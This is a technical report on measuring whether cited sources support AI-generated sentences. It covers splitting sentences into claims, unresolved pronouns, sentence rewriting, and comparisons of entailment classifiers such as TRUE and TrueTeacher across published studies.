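Kamoi and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 six worked examples and asked it to split each sentence into claims, each stating an individual fact. Crowd workers checked the output for 700 Wikipedia sentences. The claims covered all the information in 92.3% of the sentences, and 97.7% of the claims correctly stated part of their sentence. Either kind of error appeared in 8.6% of the sentences. About a third of the errors were trivial, such as ignoring text in parentheses.

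Annotators then compared each claim with the web pages that Wikipedia cites for the sentence. They labelled each claim as supported, partially supported or not supported, and marked any unsupported words. One sentence describes a Montreal bus that replaced the "Aerobus", which Groupe La Québécoise had operated privately. The cited article confirms that the new bus replaced La Québécoise's shuttle but doesn't support the words "privately" and "Groupe", so the claim about the operator is only partially supported.

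A sentence counts as supported or not supported if all its claims have that label, and otherwise as partially supported. The development set shows how much the unit matters:

| Unit | Supported | Partially supported | Not supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 33.0% | 54.7% | 12.3% |
| Claim | 55.8% | 18.2% | 25.9% |

Using the same human judgments, strict scoring gives 33.0%, while 55.8% of the pooled claims are supported. Even after splitting, nearly a fifth of the claims are only partly supported, and a yes-or-no classifier should score them 0.

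These proportions are not typical of Wikipedia, because the researchers kept only sentences that split into two to six claims and removed any sentence if an entailment model accepted all of its claims. About 16% of the original sentences remained.

### Training a smaller splitter

Deng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *WebCiteS*, trained an mT5 model on ChatGPT's output to split sentences into claims, so that they wouldn't have to pay for a commercial model at every evaluation. Their data are Chinese summaries of web search results. Language models drafted the summaries, and people corrected them and added citations. The mT5 model's claims together entailed the original sentence 92.2% of the time, compared with 89.3% for ChatGPT's. An entailment model made these judgments, so its errors affect both figures.

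The support check uses another mT5 model, which predicted the human citations with 82.3% accuracy. A document counts as a correct citation if it entails the sentence or any of its claims and does not contradict the sentence.

To test this rule, the researchers had the evaluator decide which documents each sentence should cite and compared its choices with the human citations. The evaluator found 74.5% of the human citations without splitting and 82.3% with it. (The second figure matches the model's accuracy only by coincidence.) Splitting therefore helped the evaluator find more of the partly supporting sources, while its precision, the share of its choices that matched the human citations, stayed at 77.7%.

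Splitting also raised the share of sentences that the human citations fully supported, from 84.8% to 87.3%. This is weaker evidence of an improvement, because a sentence passes if either the whole sentence or all its claims pass, so splitting cannot lower the figure.

### Splitting at the citation marks

*ALiiCE* (2024) describes a method for splitting sentences without a language model. It uses the positions of the citation marks, which some systems place in the middle of a sentence. The method splits the sentence about cups made of glass or plastic, which has a citation after each material, into "Cups can be made of glass" and "Cups can be made of plastic".

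A parser builds a dependency tree, which shows how the words of the sentence depend on one another. The method attaches each group of citation marks to the nearest word, preferably the one before it. To extract the claim for one group, it finds where that word's branch meets the branches of the other cited words, removes those other branches, and keeps the words that the claims share, such as "Cups can be made of". The TRUE classifier then scores each claim against its own citations, using ALCE's rules.

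Splitting a sentence into claims can keep a correct citation from being marked "irrelevant". In one example from ASQA, a sentence makes two claims and cites passages 3 and 4. Passage 3 supports both claims, while passage 4 supports only the second. ALCE marks passage 4 irrelevant because passage 3 entails the whole sentence and passage 4 does not. *ALiiCE* compares passage 4 with the second claim alone, so it counts the citation as correct.

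This kind of splitting lowers recall and raises precision. For GPT-3.5 answers to ASQA questions with citations inside their sentences, recall fell from 80.4 under ALCE to 75.4 under *ALiiCE*, and precision rose from 67.2 to 74.2. Recall falls because a passage cited for one claim can no longer support another. On ASQA, the average kappa between *ALiiCE* scores and three annotators was 0.71 for recall and 0.62 for precision.

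The parser makes mistakes. For example, it turned a sentence listing signs of fetal death on an X-ray into the claim that the signs "include gas Deuel's halo sign", where "gas" belongs to another part of the list. To measure the effect of such errors, the researchers had GPT-3.5 clean up every claim and ran the classifier again. The verdict changed for 5 of 1,935 claims from ASQA and 32 of 3,923 from ELI5, under 1% of each.

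The check mainly covers extra words, because GPT-3.5 was asked to delete parts that made no sense, not to restore information the parser had lost. If the claims included sentences that needed no splitting, the error rate for split sentences would be higher than these figures suggest.

A bigger limitation is that the method can't split a sentence when all its citations are at the end. Only 7.5% to 30.2% of the ASQA answers had citations inside a sentence, depending on the model and its settings. For the rest, an evaluator needs one of the other splitters.

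### Lost connections and conditions

Splitting a sentence into claims can lose the connection between them. Suppose an answer states that a bridge closed because the river flooded, and a splitter returns "The bridge closed" and "The river flooded". A source that reports both events but attributes the closure to repairs supports both claims, so the sentence gets a full score even though the source doesn't support its explanation.

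Dropping a condition can cause the opposite error. If "The drug is safe for adults without kidney disease" becomes "The drug is safe for adults", the classifier may reject the claim even though the source supports the original sentence.

In *Decomposition Dilemmas*, Hu, Long and Wang (2024) examined cases where splitting turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. They found missing details, lost logical relations, vague references, redundant fragments and changes of meaning. Vague references include pronouns, like the "She" in the claim about the Statue of Liberty. Some evaluations, such as the one in *How Grounded is Wikipedia?*, therefore rewrite claims as well as split them.

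A splitter's errors depend on its purpose. For a short text about the Sukhoi Su-57, a Russian fighter aircraft, a splitter called FActScore produced eight very small claims. One was that a factor "is its performance in combat situations", with no mention of the aircraft's success, which the factor affects. Another splitter, VeriScore, extracts only verifiable claims. It produced five and omitted the final sentence, about what the aircraft's success depends on. Omissions like this can inflate a citation score, because unsupported claims that the splitter leaves out don't lower it.

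*SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no criterion in the literature it covered that guarantees a split will preserve truth. An evaluator can still catch some losses by joining the claims and testing whether they entail the original sentence. *DecMetrics* (2025) measures completeness by the probability of this entailment. In the bridge example, the two events together don't entail that one caused the other, so the split should get a low score.

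Another safeguard is to also test the evidence against the full statement. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) uses the split to structure the check but requires the evidence to entail the whole claim. In citation scoring, a sentence that fails as a whole even though all its claims pass is a good candidate for human review, because either the split lost some of the meaning or the classifier had trouble with the longer sentence.

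### How the number of claims changes the score

Different splitters divide the same text into different numbers of claims. Hu, Long and Wang ran three of them on the WiCE sentences and got averages of 2.6, 3.1 and 3.9 claims per sentence. For longer ChatGPT answers, the averages were 5.1, 5.4 and 8.7. In *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), ChatGPT and human annotators produced different numbers of claims for 66 of 277 sentences, and ChatGPT produced more for 48 of those 66.

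These differences change the graded score even when the sentence and its sources stay the same. In the Statue of Liberty example, the source supports 2 of 3 claims. If the splitter separates the shackle from the chain, the score becomes 3/4. If it also adds the trivial claim "She has feet", the score becomes 4/5. In every version, the claim that she walks forward is unsupported and the three-level label is "partial". Graded scores are therefore comparable only if they come from the same splitter, while three-level labels depend less on which splitter is used.

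Deng and colleagues measure redundancy by finding claims that entail each other and counting all but the first as duplicates. That test would miss "She has feet", which follows from the claim about the shackle but does not entail it. Removing every claim that follows from another would catch it.

Splitting too little also inflates scores. An error analysis in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that the system sometimes failed to split statements with several parts, then accepted them on partial evidence.

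Splitters can also get stuck in repetition loops. In *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?*, Boufouss, Pommeret and colleagues (2026) found that this happened to theirs on 7% of the sentences in ANLI. They removed duplicates and overlong claims, allowed at most 16 claims per sentence, and used the original sentence if no usable claims remained. Without such limits, one faulty split could dominate a score that pools claims.

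Splitting a sentence into claims also increases the number of classifier runs. If a sentence with three citations is split into three claims, ALCE's full test can take 21 runs instead of seven, not counting the splitting itself.

### When splitting makes verdicts more accurate

If the classifier outputs only yes or no, a graded score requires splitting the sentence in some way. The evidence is mixed on whether splitting also improves the verdict on the whole sentence.

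Kamoi and colleagues found gains in most of their tests. They used T5 models trained on ANLI, with 3 billion parameters in the larger one, and compared ROC AUC with and without splitting:

| Test data | Smaller T5, whole | Smaller T5, split | Larger T5, whole | Larger T5, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WiCE | 79.2 | 83.3 | 80.2 | 83.2 |
| VitaminC, longest claims | 80.2 | 87.2 | 90.6 | 92.8 |
| PAWS, longest sentences | 83.7 | 86.1 | 89.5 | 88.8 |
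| FRANK, one-sentence summaries | 86.7 | 89.7 | 93.2 | 93.7 |

The smaller model gained more on every dataset. Hu, Long and Wang found a similar pattern with newer models. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on supported and unsupported texts, where guessing gives 50%. On the WiCE sentences, the FActScore splitter raised the balanced accuracy of AlignScore, a weak model in this test, from 54.8% to 56.9%. It lowered that of a 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck, a model built to check claims against documents, from 80.0% to 71.1%.

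Their explanation is that splitting makes each decision easier but adds errors with every claim. A weak model gains more from the easier decisions than it loses to the errors, while a strong model gains little because it could already handle the whole sentence. Correcting the splits can recover much of the loss. When GPT-4o-mini checked ChatGPT answers, the FActScore splitter lowered its balanced accuracy from 65.3% to 57.9%. After a language model reviewed and revised the claims, it rose to 67.0%.

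These experiments also searched for new evidence for every claim, which adds errors. Citation scoring avoids those errors because its passages are fixed. But retrieval can also make splitting more useful. *QuanTemp* (2024) found that splitting helped most with numerical claims whose evidence conflicted, and attributed this to better evidence for partly correct claims. An evaluator checking passages a system has already cited can't expect that benefit.

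The tests in *MiniCheck* (2024) are closer to citation scoring because the documents are fixed. A sentence passed only if all its claims passed. Across eight models, splitting changed the average balanced accuracy by between −3.3 and +1.2 points. GPT-4 gained 0.3 points, but running it on about 13,000 examples cost $212 instead of $107. The researchers advise against splitting for this purpose until it brings a clear gain in accuracy.

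Giving each claim its own evidence may matter more than splitting the text into claims. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model decide whether rumours from Twitter were true or false. The model's F1 was 0.564 when it was given the whole rumour and all the evidence. Adding the claims and repeating all the evidence after each one gave 0.587, which was not a statistically significant difference. Pairing each claim with only the sentences that annotators had selected for it gave 0.627.

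Both split versions also gave the model human annotators' labels for each claim: true, false or unverified. Without those labels, F1 with the selected sentences fell to 0.549, below the result for the whole rumour. With labels the Qwen model predicted itself, F1 was 0.596 with the selected sentences and 0.434 with all the evidence repeated. Matching evidence to claims therefore helps only if the labels are fairly reliable.

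The best size for a claim also depends on the model checking it. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) uses the checking model's confidence to decide how finely to split a text. That confidence was closely related to the model's accuracy.

None of these comparisons measured how splitting affects the TRUE classifier's verdicts on whole sentences. *MiniCheck* reports that the classifier, listed as "T5-NLI-Mixed", had a balanced accuracy of only 55.3% on unsplit WiCE sentences. If weak models benefit most from splitting, TRUE should benefit on sentences like these. An evaluator can test this by scoring the same labelled sentences whole and split before adopting splitting, which takes more computation.

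## Unclear pronouns and missing antecedents

One of the claims split from the Statue of Liberty sentence was "She walks forward", which doesn't identify "she". Whole sentences often have the same problem, because writers name a subject once and then call it "he", "it" or "the album". A reader can find the antecedent, which is what the word refers to, a line or two above. In ALCE, the TRUE classifier can't do this because it receives each generated sentence without the rest of the answer.

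### Judging a sentence by its meaning in context

In the AIS example about George Harrison, a user asks for the title of his first solo album and then how old he was when it came out. The system answers, "He was 25 years old." Taken alone, that sentence could be about almost any man. Rashkin and colleagues therefore don't apply the "according to" test to the sentence itself. Their full definition has four conditions:

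1. The system provides a source with the sentence.
2. The sentence has a clear meaning in its context.
3. A paraphrase that spells out this meaning is a statement that can stand alone.
4. A generic hearer would accept that, according to the source, the paraphrase holds.

Linguists call such a paraphrase an *explicature*. Here the explicature is that Harrison was 25 when "Wonderwall Music" was released. The fragment "25 years old" would have the same explicature if it answered the same question.

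A sentence that names its subject may still be incomplete. Rashkin and colleagues also reject "George Harrison was 25 years old" as a standalone statement, because the time when he was that age is missing.

Human raters can follow this standard because they see the conversation. In *RARR*, Gao and colleagues told raters first to work out what a sentence means from the question and the surrounding sentences, ignoring the evidence, and then to compare that meaning with the evidence. A classifier that receives only the sentence has to skip the first step.

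### Where the reference breaks

The same low score can have three different causes, and they call for different responses:

| Problem | Example | What is at fault | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The generated sentence refers to something earlier in the answer or conversation | "He was 25 years old" | The evaluation, which removed the context | Restore the context or rewrite the sentence |
| The cited passage refers to something outside the passage | "His debut solo album", in a passage that never names Harrison | The way the evaluation cut up the document | Add the title or more of the document |
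| The pronoun has no clear antecedent anywhere | "It was 25", as an answer about Harrison's age | The answer | Count it as a fault |

The titles ALCE adds help with pronouns in the cited passage. *Decontextualization* (Choi, Palomaki and colleagues, 2021) found the document title crucial when people rewrote Wikipedia sentences to stand alone. But a title names only the main subject, so in an article about an album, "he" could be the singer, the producer or a reviewer. In the paper's pilot study, annotators needed the full document for 10–20% of the examples.

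Adding titles can also lower citation precision. Suppose a sentence about Harrison cites two consecutive passages from his biography. The first introduces him by name, and the second begins with "He" and contains the fact. Without titles, neither passage supports the sentence alone, but together they do, so ALCE keeps both citations. With a title, the second passage is enough by itself, so ALCE marks the first citation irrelevant and precision falls from 2/2 to 1/2. The lower figure is correct under ALCE's rules, because the second passage needed the first only to identify "He".

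### When the answer itself is unclear

Some sentences have no explicature. If the system had answered the question about Harrison's age with "the band was The Beatles", nobody could tell which band it meant, because the conversation hadn't mentioned one. Such a sentence fails the AIS definition whatever its source contains, and no repair should make it pass, because a reader couldn't interpret it either.

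Rashkin and colleagues look for these cases in a separate step. Raters first decide whether they understand the output and see the source only if they do. Hiding the source matters because raters tend to forgive unclear output when they can use the source to fill the gaps. This step was meant mainly to catch unclear antecedents, though it also catches garbled grammar.

In the study, T5 models without special training gave understandable conversational answers 43–47% of the time, which rose to 98–99% after training on the task. For news summaries, the share of understandable outputs was 90% for all three systems and 86% for journalists' reference summaries. Current models write more clearly than the older ones studied, so these rates are a poor guide to how often the fault occurs now.

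People also disagree about which references are unclear. On 50 news summaries, the trained raters agreed with two experts only 60% of the time about whether a summary was understandable. Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa corrects for chance agreement, was −0.04, about what guessing would produce. The experts objected to vague wording that the raters accepted.

Evaluations count these failures differently. Suppose raters can't understand one output in ten, and sources support the other nine. Rashkin and colleagues would report that 90% are interpretable and that 100% of those are attributable. *RARR* instructs raters to mark an unclear sentence as unsupported, so its attribution score would be 90%. ALCE has no clarity check, so the classifier scores the unclear sentence 0 or 1 like any other.

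### Missed support

Zhang and colleagues give one real case in which an unclear reference may have caused a wrong score. The statement is "Others believe that performance-enhancing drugs should be allowed in sports". The cited text argues that if children may train as professional athletes, they should be allowed to take "the same drugs", provided the drugs are no more dangerous than the training. The human label was full support, but AutoAIS scored the pair only 0.055.

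Zhang and colleagues suggest that the classifier may have failed because the text doesn't specify which drugs it refers to. The unresolved phrase is in the source, so rewriting the statement would not have helped. The classifier received only a chunk of the web page, and the antecedent may have been in another chunk. Another possible explanation is that the text makes a conditional argument about children, while the statement is about sport in general. A strict reader might therefore withhold full support even after learning which drugs were meant.

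*FIZZ* (Yang, Yoon and colleagues, 2024), which presents a system for detecting errors in news summaries, reports that NLI models often miss an entailment when one text uses a pronoun and the other a name. In its example, a claim names the footballer Chris Gunter, while the source calls him "he". Replacing the pronoun with his name, with no other change, raised the entailment score from 0.09 to 0.83. The paper used the NLI model from SummaC, not TRUE, so the size of the effect on TRUE could be different.

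### What a missed pronoun does to the scores

A missed pronoun costs more than one point of recall, because ALCE counts a citation as precise only if its sentence has full support.

In an invented answer of ten sentences about Harrison, seven sentences name him and have one citation each. The other three begin with "He" and have two citations each. A person who reads the whole answer finds every sentence supported and every citation useful, but the classifier fails to connect "He" with Harrison in all three.

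| | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reading | 10/10 | 13/13 | 1.00 |
| Classifier that misses "He" in three sentences | 7/10 | 7/13 | 0.61 |

Precision falls further than recall because the sentences with pronouns have more citations. A second system that presented the same facts and sources but repeated "George Harrison" in every sentence would get a perfect score. The more awkward prose would therefore score higher, and a model trained with this metric could learn to write that way.

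### Taking "he" to be whoever the passage is about

A classifier can also make the opposite error and accept a citation that refers to the wrong person, because of how researchers made the training data. For SNLI and MNLI, annotators wrote hypotheses about a given premise, and those who labelled the pairs assumed that both texts described the same situation. Chen, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference*, call this assumption *reference determinacy*.

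In one SNLI example, the premise is about a black race car starting up in front of a crowd, and the hypothesis is about a man driving down a lonely road. All five annotators chose contradiction, which makes sense only if the two texts describe the same event. Otherwise, they are about different drivers, and the label should be neutral.

The assumption is reasonable for building a dataset but risky for checking citations, where we often need to know whether the source is about the right person. For example, the sentence "He was 25 years old", written about Harrison, might cite a page about a different musician who was 25 when he joined his band. If we assume both texts are about the same man, the page entails the sentence, so a classifier trained on that assumption may return 1 even though the page has no information about Harrison.

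Chen and colleagues studied such mismatches by taking claims from FEVER and VitaminC, searching Wikipedia for passages, and running an NLI model on each claim and retrieved sentence. They sampled pairs that the model had labelled entailment or contradiction but whose sentence came from the wrong page, then labelled 1,143 pairs by hand. The evidence was neutral in 905 of them, contradicted the claim in 66 and entailed it in 37. The other 135 were ambiguous because the label depended on what an unclear reference meant.

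In one ambiguous pair, the claim is that Sabbir Khan made his directorial debut in 2001. The evidence is that "he" made his directorial debut in 2009, with no name given. The model predicted contradiction, which is right only if "he" is Khan.

Chen and colleagues then trained T5-large, a much smaller model than TRUE, on different combinations of five datasets. When they used SNLI, MNLI, FEVER and VitaminC, all of which are also in TRUE's training data, only 50% of the model's entailment verdicts were correct. Adding the fifth dataset, ANLI, lowered the figure to 26%. Gemini Ultra, a general language model given eight worked examples, reached 57%.

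These percentages overstate the risk of error for ordinary citations, because the test contains only pairs that another NLI model had already misjudged or come close to misjudging. The precision and recall figures imply that the model trained on the four datasets shared with TRUE labeled 62 pairs as entailment, 31 of them wrongly. Those 31 errors are about 3% of the 971 pairs without entailment. The rate was about 10% for the model trained on all five datasets.

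The counts also add up to 1,008 pairs, so the results leave out the 135 ambiguous ones. The results therefore measure how often a model accepts evidence about the wrong thing, and only indirectly how it handles an unresolved pronoun.

False contradictions were far more common in this test, but they matter less for citation scores because TRUE outputs 0 for both contradiction and neutral.

People sometimes make the same assumption about names. In an example from Rashkin and colleagues, an answer says John Mayer created a charity. The source calls the founder just "Mayer" where it reports this, although his full name appears later. The trained raters accepted the source but the experts did not. Rashkin and colleagues suggest that the different forms of the name left some doubt about whether this was the same man. The instructions in *RARR* require the stricter judgment. If a source reports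 that a basketball team won its first national championship but doesn't identify the tournament, raters must not accept it as support for a sentence about the 2017 tournament.

Missed support and false support can also cancel out in the overall score. In another invented answer, ten sentences have one citation each. Eight cite good sources, and two cite pages about the wrong man. The classifier rejects two of the good citations because of pronouns and accepts both of the bad ones. Recall is 8/10, the correct score, although four of the ten verdicts are wrong. An accurate overall score therefore doesn't show that the classifier resolves pronouns correctly.

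Changing the training data can reduce false support. *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference* reports a later experiment in which the researchers removed entailment and contradiction pairs whose two texts shared few words (a Jaccard index of 0.15 or less), because the labels of such pairs probably depended on assuming a shared context. The precision of entailment verdicts rose to 32%, but the paper gives the starting value as 26% in one place and 16% in another, so the size of the gain is unclear. Users of the released TRUE classifier would have to retrain it to benefit, so changing the text it receives is more practical.

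### Rewriting the sentence

Decontextualization is the most complete repair. Choi and colleagues define it as rewriting a sentence so that a reader can understand it without context, without changing its truth conditions. One of their examples, from an article on Croatia at the football World Cup, begins "Their best result thus far was reaching the 2018 final". The rewrite replaces "Their" with the name of the national team and adds "in the FIFA World Cup", since the original sentence doesn't name the competition.

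"Decontextualization: Making Sentences Stand-Alone" collected Wikipedia sentences rewritten to make sense out of context and trained T5 models on them. About 60% of the training sentences could be rewritten to stand alone, 31% already did, and 9% depended too heavily on the surrounding text. The sentences in the last group were often part of a story. Encyclopedia articles were easier to work with than news or fiction, so the method may work less well on answers that tell a story or develop an argument.

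Two of the researchers compared rewrites by the 11-billion-parameter T5 model with human ones on 100 sentences that both the model and a person had edited. They judged 67.5% of the model's rewrites to be sufficient and correct, compared with 78.5% of the human ones. The model more often left out a necessary change than invented facts, which it seldom did. It was especially likely to miss a change when the unclear name or pronoun did not refer to the subject of the page.

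In *RARR*, Gao and colleagues applied this model to each sentence before scoring it with auto-AIS. The input contained the question or conversation, followed by the whole generated passage with the sentence marked. The model returned either a rewrite or a code meaning that rewriting was unnecessary or impossible. They used beam search with a beam size of 8, keeping the eight most promising partial outputs at each step, and discarded any result whose length differed by more than four tokens.

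The length limit keeps out long additions, but it can also block a necessary one. It allows "He was 25 years old" to become "George Harrison was 25 years old". The full AIS paraphrase, which adds that this was when "Wonderwall Music" came out, is six words longer than the original and would be discarded. The shorter version identifies Harrison but not when he was 25, so a source that says he was 25 at some other time could pass.

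Gao and colleagues included answers from the dialogue model LaMDA. These answers tended to contain pronouns and implicit references. They scored 18.8 on auto-AIS and 13.2 with human raters before editing by RARR, and 29.4 and 28.3 after. The automatic score was higher than the human score both times, whereas it would have been lower if missed pronouns were the main source of error. But without a run that skipped the rewriting, we can't tell how much the rewriting contributed.

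### Replacing pronouns in both texts

Coreference resolution finds the expressions in a text that refer to the same thing. A program can then replace each pronoun with the matching name. This fixes less than decontextualization does, since it can turn "Their" into "Croatia's" but can't add the name of a competition that the sentence leaves out. On sentences that every annotator had changed, a coreference system matched one of the human rewrites 13% of the time, compared with 32% for Choi and colleagues' large T5 model.

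The advantage is that it works on the source as well as on the generated text. Yang and colleagues ran an 11-billion-parameter coreference model on both the news article and its summary and replaced pronouns by rule. They split the summary into claims and compared every claim with each sentence of the article. The results below show balanced accuracy in detecting faulty summaries, before a later step that gives the NLI model several sentences at once:

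| Texts with pronouns replaced | CNN/Daily Mail summaries | XSum summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 63.2% | 66.4% |
| Article only | 65.7% | 67.8% |
| Claims only | 66.2% | 66.6% |
| Both | 72.2% | 66.3% |

For the CNN/Daily Mail summaries, changing both texts improved results by 9.0 points, more than the two separate gains combined. This is probably because changing only one text can create a new mismatch between a name in one and a pronoun in the other. Changing both didn't help with the XSum summaries. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to style, since the CNN/Daily Mail summaries stay closer to the article's wording.

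The gain in citation scoring may be smaller because a single sentence of an article often lacks the antecedent, while a 100-word ALCE passage with its title will include it more often. The results are also accuracy scores for whole summaries, so they can't be converted into a change in citation recall.

Automatic pronoun resolution can hide a fault in an answer. *AmbiCoref* (Yuan, Malaviya and Yatskar, 2023) tested coreference models on pairs of sentences, such as "Abby told Brittney that she upset Courtney" and the same sentence with "hugged" in place of "upset". In the first, it is unclear who "she" is, while in the second "she" clearly means Abby. People were less sure about the ambiguous sentences, but most of the models gave nearly the same output for both kinds. A program that replaces "she" with "Abby" in both gives the first sentence a clear meaning that it did not have in the answer.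 An evaluator should therefore check whether sentences are clear before replacing their pronouns.

### Adding the question or earlier sentences

An evaluator can also leave the sentence unchanged and give the classifier more context. Bohnet and colleagues did this for short answers by asking whether the source entails the question and answer together. The question gives meaning to an answer that is only a date or a name. They accepted the citation if the probability of "1" was at least 0.5.

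The question helps only if it contains the antecedent. In the Harrison conversation, the user's second question is how old "he" was when "it" was released. Neither pronoun has an antecedent in that question, so an evaluator would also need to include the earlier question and answer.

Where the extra text goes matters because the source has to support everything in the hypothesis, including any earlier sentence added to it. Suppose the earlier sentence gives the album's release date with its own citation. If the source for Harrison's age doesn't mention that date, the age sentence will fail even though it doesn't state the date.

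If the premise includes the earlier sentence from the answer, that sentence can count as evidence for the next one. For example, an answer might first state, without a source, that Harrison was born in February 1943 and released the album in November 1968. Those dates entail that he was 25, so a next sentence giving that age would pass even if it cited an irrelevant page. The premise should therefore exclude generated text.

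Xu and colleagues avoid this choice by giving the judge the full response when it evaluates each citation. The judge must then be able to follow instructions about which text to check and which to use only as background. TRUE has no separate input for background.

### Rewrites that add too much

A rewrite can cause a failure by adding a detail that the cited source doesn't contain. Choi and colleagues allowed annotators to insert background, such as describing Charles Darwin as an English naturalist and biologist. They found such additions in about 10% of a sample of 200 examples. These additions help readers, but an entailment classifier will treat them as further claims to verify. A source that fully supports the original sentence about Darwin may not mention his nationality.

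The problem is worst for split claims, which have even less context than sentences. Gunjal and Durrett (2024), in *Molecular Facts*, argue that a claim should contain enough information to identify its subject and as little else as possible. They illustrate this with the claim "She was a medallist at the European Athletics Championships in 1986", taken from an answer about the Swedish footballer Ann Jansson. Replacing "She" with "Ann Jansson" isn't enough, because a source about someone else with that name could seem to confirm the claim. Adding "the Swedish footballer" tells the two apart. Her date of birth and club would too, but few sources that mention her will include both.

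Their own method uses GPT-4 Turbo in two steps. The model first identifies the claim's subject and checks whether other people or things share its name. If so, it chooses a type of distinguishing detail, such as profession, birth year or location, and then rewrites the claim to include it. For example, it might add a profession to "Charles Osgood", while "Julius Robert Oppenheimer" needs no addition. The method relies on the model's knowledge, so it can miss a lesser-known namesake.

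To measure the harm from unnecessary details, Gunjal and Durrett took 812 claims from ChatGPT answers and rewrote them with two other prompts, one stricter than the other about adding information. One claim was that an album came out in 2018. The rewrite named the album, "Blackpink in Your Area", but also added that it is a compilation. They then had a language model write evidence that supported the original claim but left out the added fact, and checked both versions of the claim against it with AlignScore.

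| Rewriting prompt | Claims whose verdict changed from supported to unsupported | Share of these that people judged to contain too much | Resulting share of all claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter | 3.94% | 43.8% | 1.7% |
| Looser | 13.42% | 72.5% | 9.7% |

The last column averages about 6%. At that rate, an answer with 15 claims would contain at least one such error about 60% of the time, if the errors were independent. However, the evidence was designed to expose the problem, and real sources will sometimes include the added fact. The experiment therefore supports choosing a strict prompt, but it is weaker evidence for how far a citation score will fall.

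Even a necessary addition to a claim can lower its score if the citation is very narrow. *LAQuer* (2025) studies systems that find the source of text that a user selects. One method it tests uses short source spans that the text generator had already chosen. This method did best when the selected facts kept their original wording. When the facts were rewritten to stand alone, its AutoAIS scores were as low as 58 for summaries of several documents and 53.6 for long answers. The short spans often lacked evidence for the added context.

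A low score of this kind is fair if the reader sees only the cited span, because the missing name is a real gap in the citation. But if the citation opens a whole article titled "George Harrison", a span that begins with "He" is good evidence, and the evaluator should add the title to the premise.

### Measuring what a repair changes

No study found for this report measures how much any of these repairs changes citation recall. The *FIZZ* results cover the accuracy of verdicts on summaries, and the *LAQuer* results cover one method's source spans.

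The comparison itself would be simple. Researchers would take cited answers from current systems and have people judge every sentence with the whole answer and the source available. Before seeing the sources, the same people would mark which sentences depend on earlier text and whether the reference is clear. The TRUE classifier would then score several versions of each sentence:

- the original sentence alone;
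- an automatic rewrite;
- a human rewrite, to show what an almost perfect repair could achieve;
- the original with pronouns replaced in both the sentence and the source;
- the original with the question and earlier sentences added to the hypothesis.

The passages, titles and cutoff would stay the same. Besides recall, the researchers would report how many verdicts changed from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 0, and how many of those changes agreed with the human judgments. Recall alone would hide changes that cancel out. The researchers would also pair each sentence that contains a pronoun with a passage about a different person who fits the description. Every verdict of 1 on these pairs is a false acceptance, and a good repair should produce fewer of them.

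An evaluator who can't run the full comparison can still calculate the most that repairing references could add to recall. This limit is the share of all sentences that score 0 and refer to something outside themselves or their cited passages. If recall is 60% and these sentences are 12% of the total, repairing every reference could raise recall to at most 72%. The actual gain would probably be smaller, because some of these sentences fail for other reasons.

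## Choosing between TRUE, later entailment models and language-model graders

The TRUE classifier has no label for partial support and no separate input for the context that explains a pronoun. An evaluator who needs either can change the text given to TRUE or use a different judge. Newer entailment models also give yes-or-no verdicts, so they fit into ALCE's formulas without other changes. A language-model grader, a general model prompted to judge support, can choose among three labels and read the whole answer, but its verdicts depend on the prompt and the model used.

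### Later entailment models

TrueTeacher (2023) is the best-known successor to TRUE. Like TRUE, it is an 11-billion-parameter T5 model. Its training data include summaries that a large language model labelled as consistent or inconsistent with their sources.

Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute First, then Generate*, compared the two models before choosing one. Human annotators had judged whether the citations fully supported each sentence of a set of summaries and answers. The researchers correlated these judgments with each model's scores, calculated once from yes-or-no verdicts and once from the average probability of "1":

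| Judge | Kendall's tau | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| TRUE, verdicts | 0.466 | 0.522 |
| TrueTeacher, verdicts | 0.455 | 0.513 |
| TRUE, averaged probabilities | 0.348 | 0.418 |
| TrueTeacher, averaged probabilities | 0.341 | 0.415 |

TRUE's lead over TrueTeacher is too small to matter. The published 95% intervals for Kendall's tau (0.46 to 0.47 for TRUE and 0.45 to 0.46 for TrueTeacher) make the lead look more certain than it is. Slobodkin and colleagues averaged the correlations from 1,000 random samples of 150 examples. Intervals this narrow probably describe the uncertainty of that average, which shrinks as the number of samples grows. For a single set of 150 examples, a correlation of this size is uncertain by about 0.1 either way.

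The drop from verdicts to averaged probabilities is about ten times larger. Ties may explain it, because many texts have support for every sentence and people give them all the same perfect score. Yes-or-no verdicts can reproduce those ties, but averaged probabilities give one perfect text 0.97 and another 0.95, which ranks them in an order that the human scores don't contain. This is a reason to avoid the RARR version of AutoAIS, which averages probabilities, when the aim is to rank answers.

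The same paper has evidence on source length. For one set of questions, a system built on ALCE's method cited whole documents, with an average of 2,153 tokens per sentence. TRUE accepted 49.8% of its sentences, while human raters accepted 87.6%. The rates were much closer for a second system, which cited short spans averaging 48 tokens. TRUE accepted 89.3% of its sentences and human raters accepted 94.4%.

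Part of the gap for whole documents comes from uncited sentences, which made up 26.9% of the first system's output. The human score is too high for raters to have counted all of these as failures, so they must have left them out or seen a different selection. If TRUE's score does count them as failures, TRUE accepted about 68% of the cited sentences, still well below the human figure. On summaries that cited 844 tokens per sentence, TRUE and the raters almost agreed, at 88.7% and 89.3%, so the length of the cited text may not be the only cause of the gap.

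Very short citations cause a different problem. One of the fine-tuned systems cited sentence fragments, and TRUE accepted 44.9% of the sentences in its answers. When Slobodkin and colleagues expanded each fragment to the full sentence around it, the figure rose to 69.2%. Some of the increase is legitimate because the full sentences contain more evidence, but the fragments were also often ungrammatical, which may have lowered the original score. A fair comparison of two judges therefore requires giving both the same premises.

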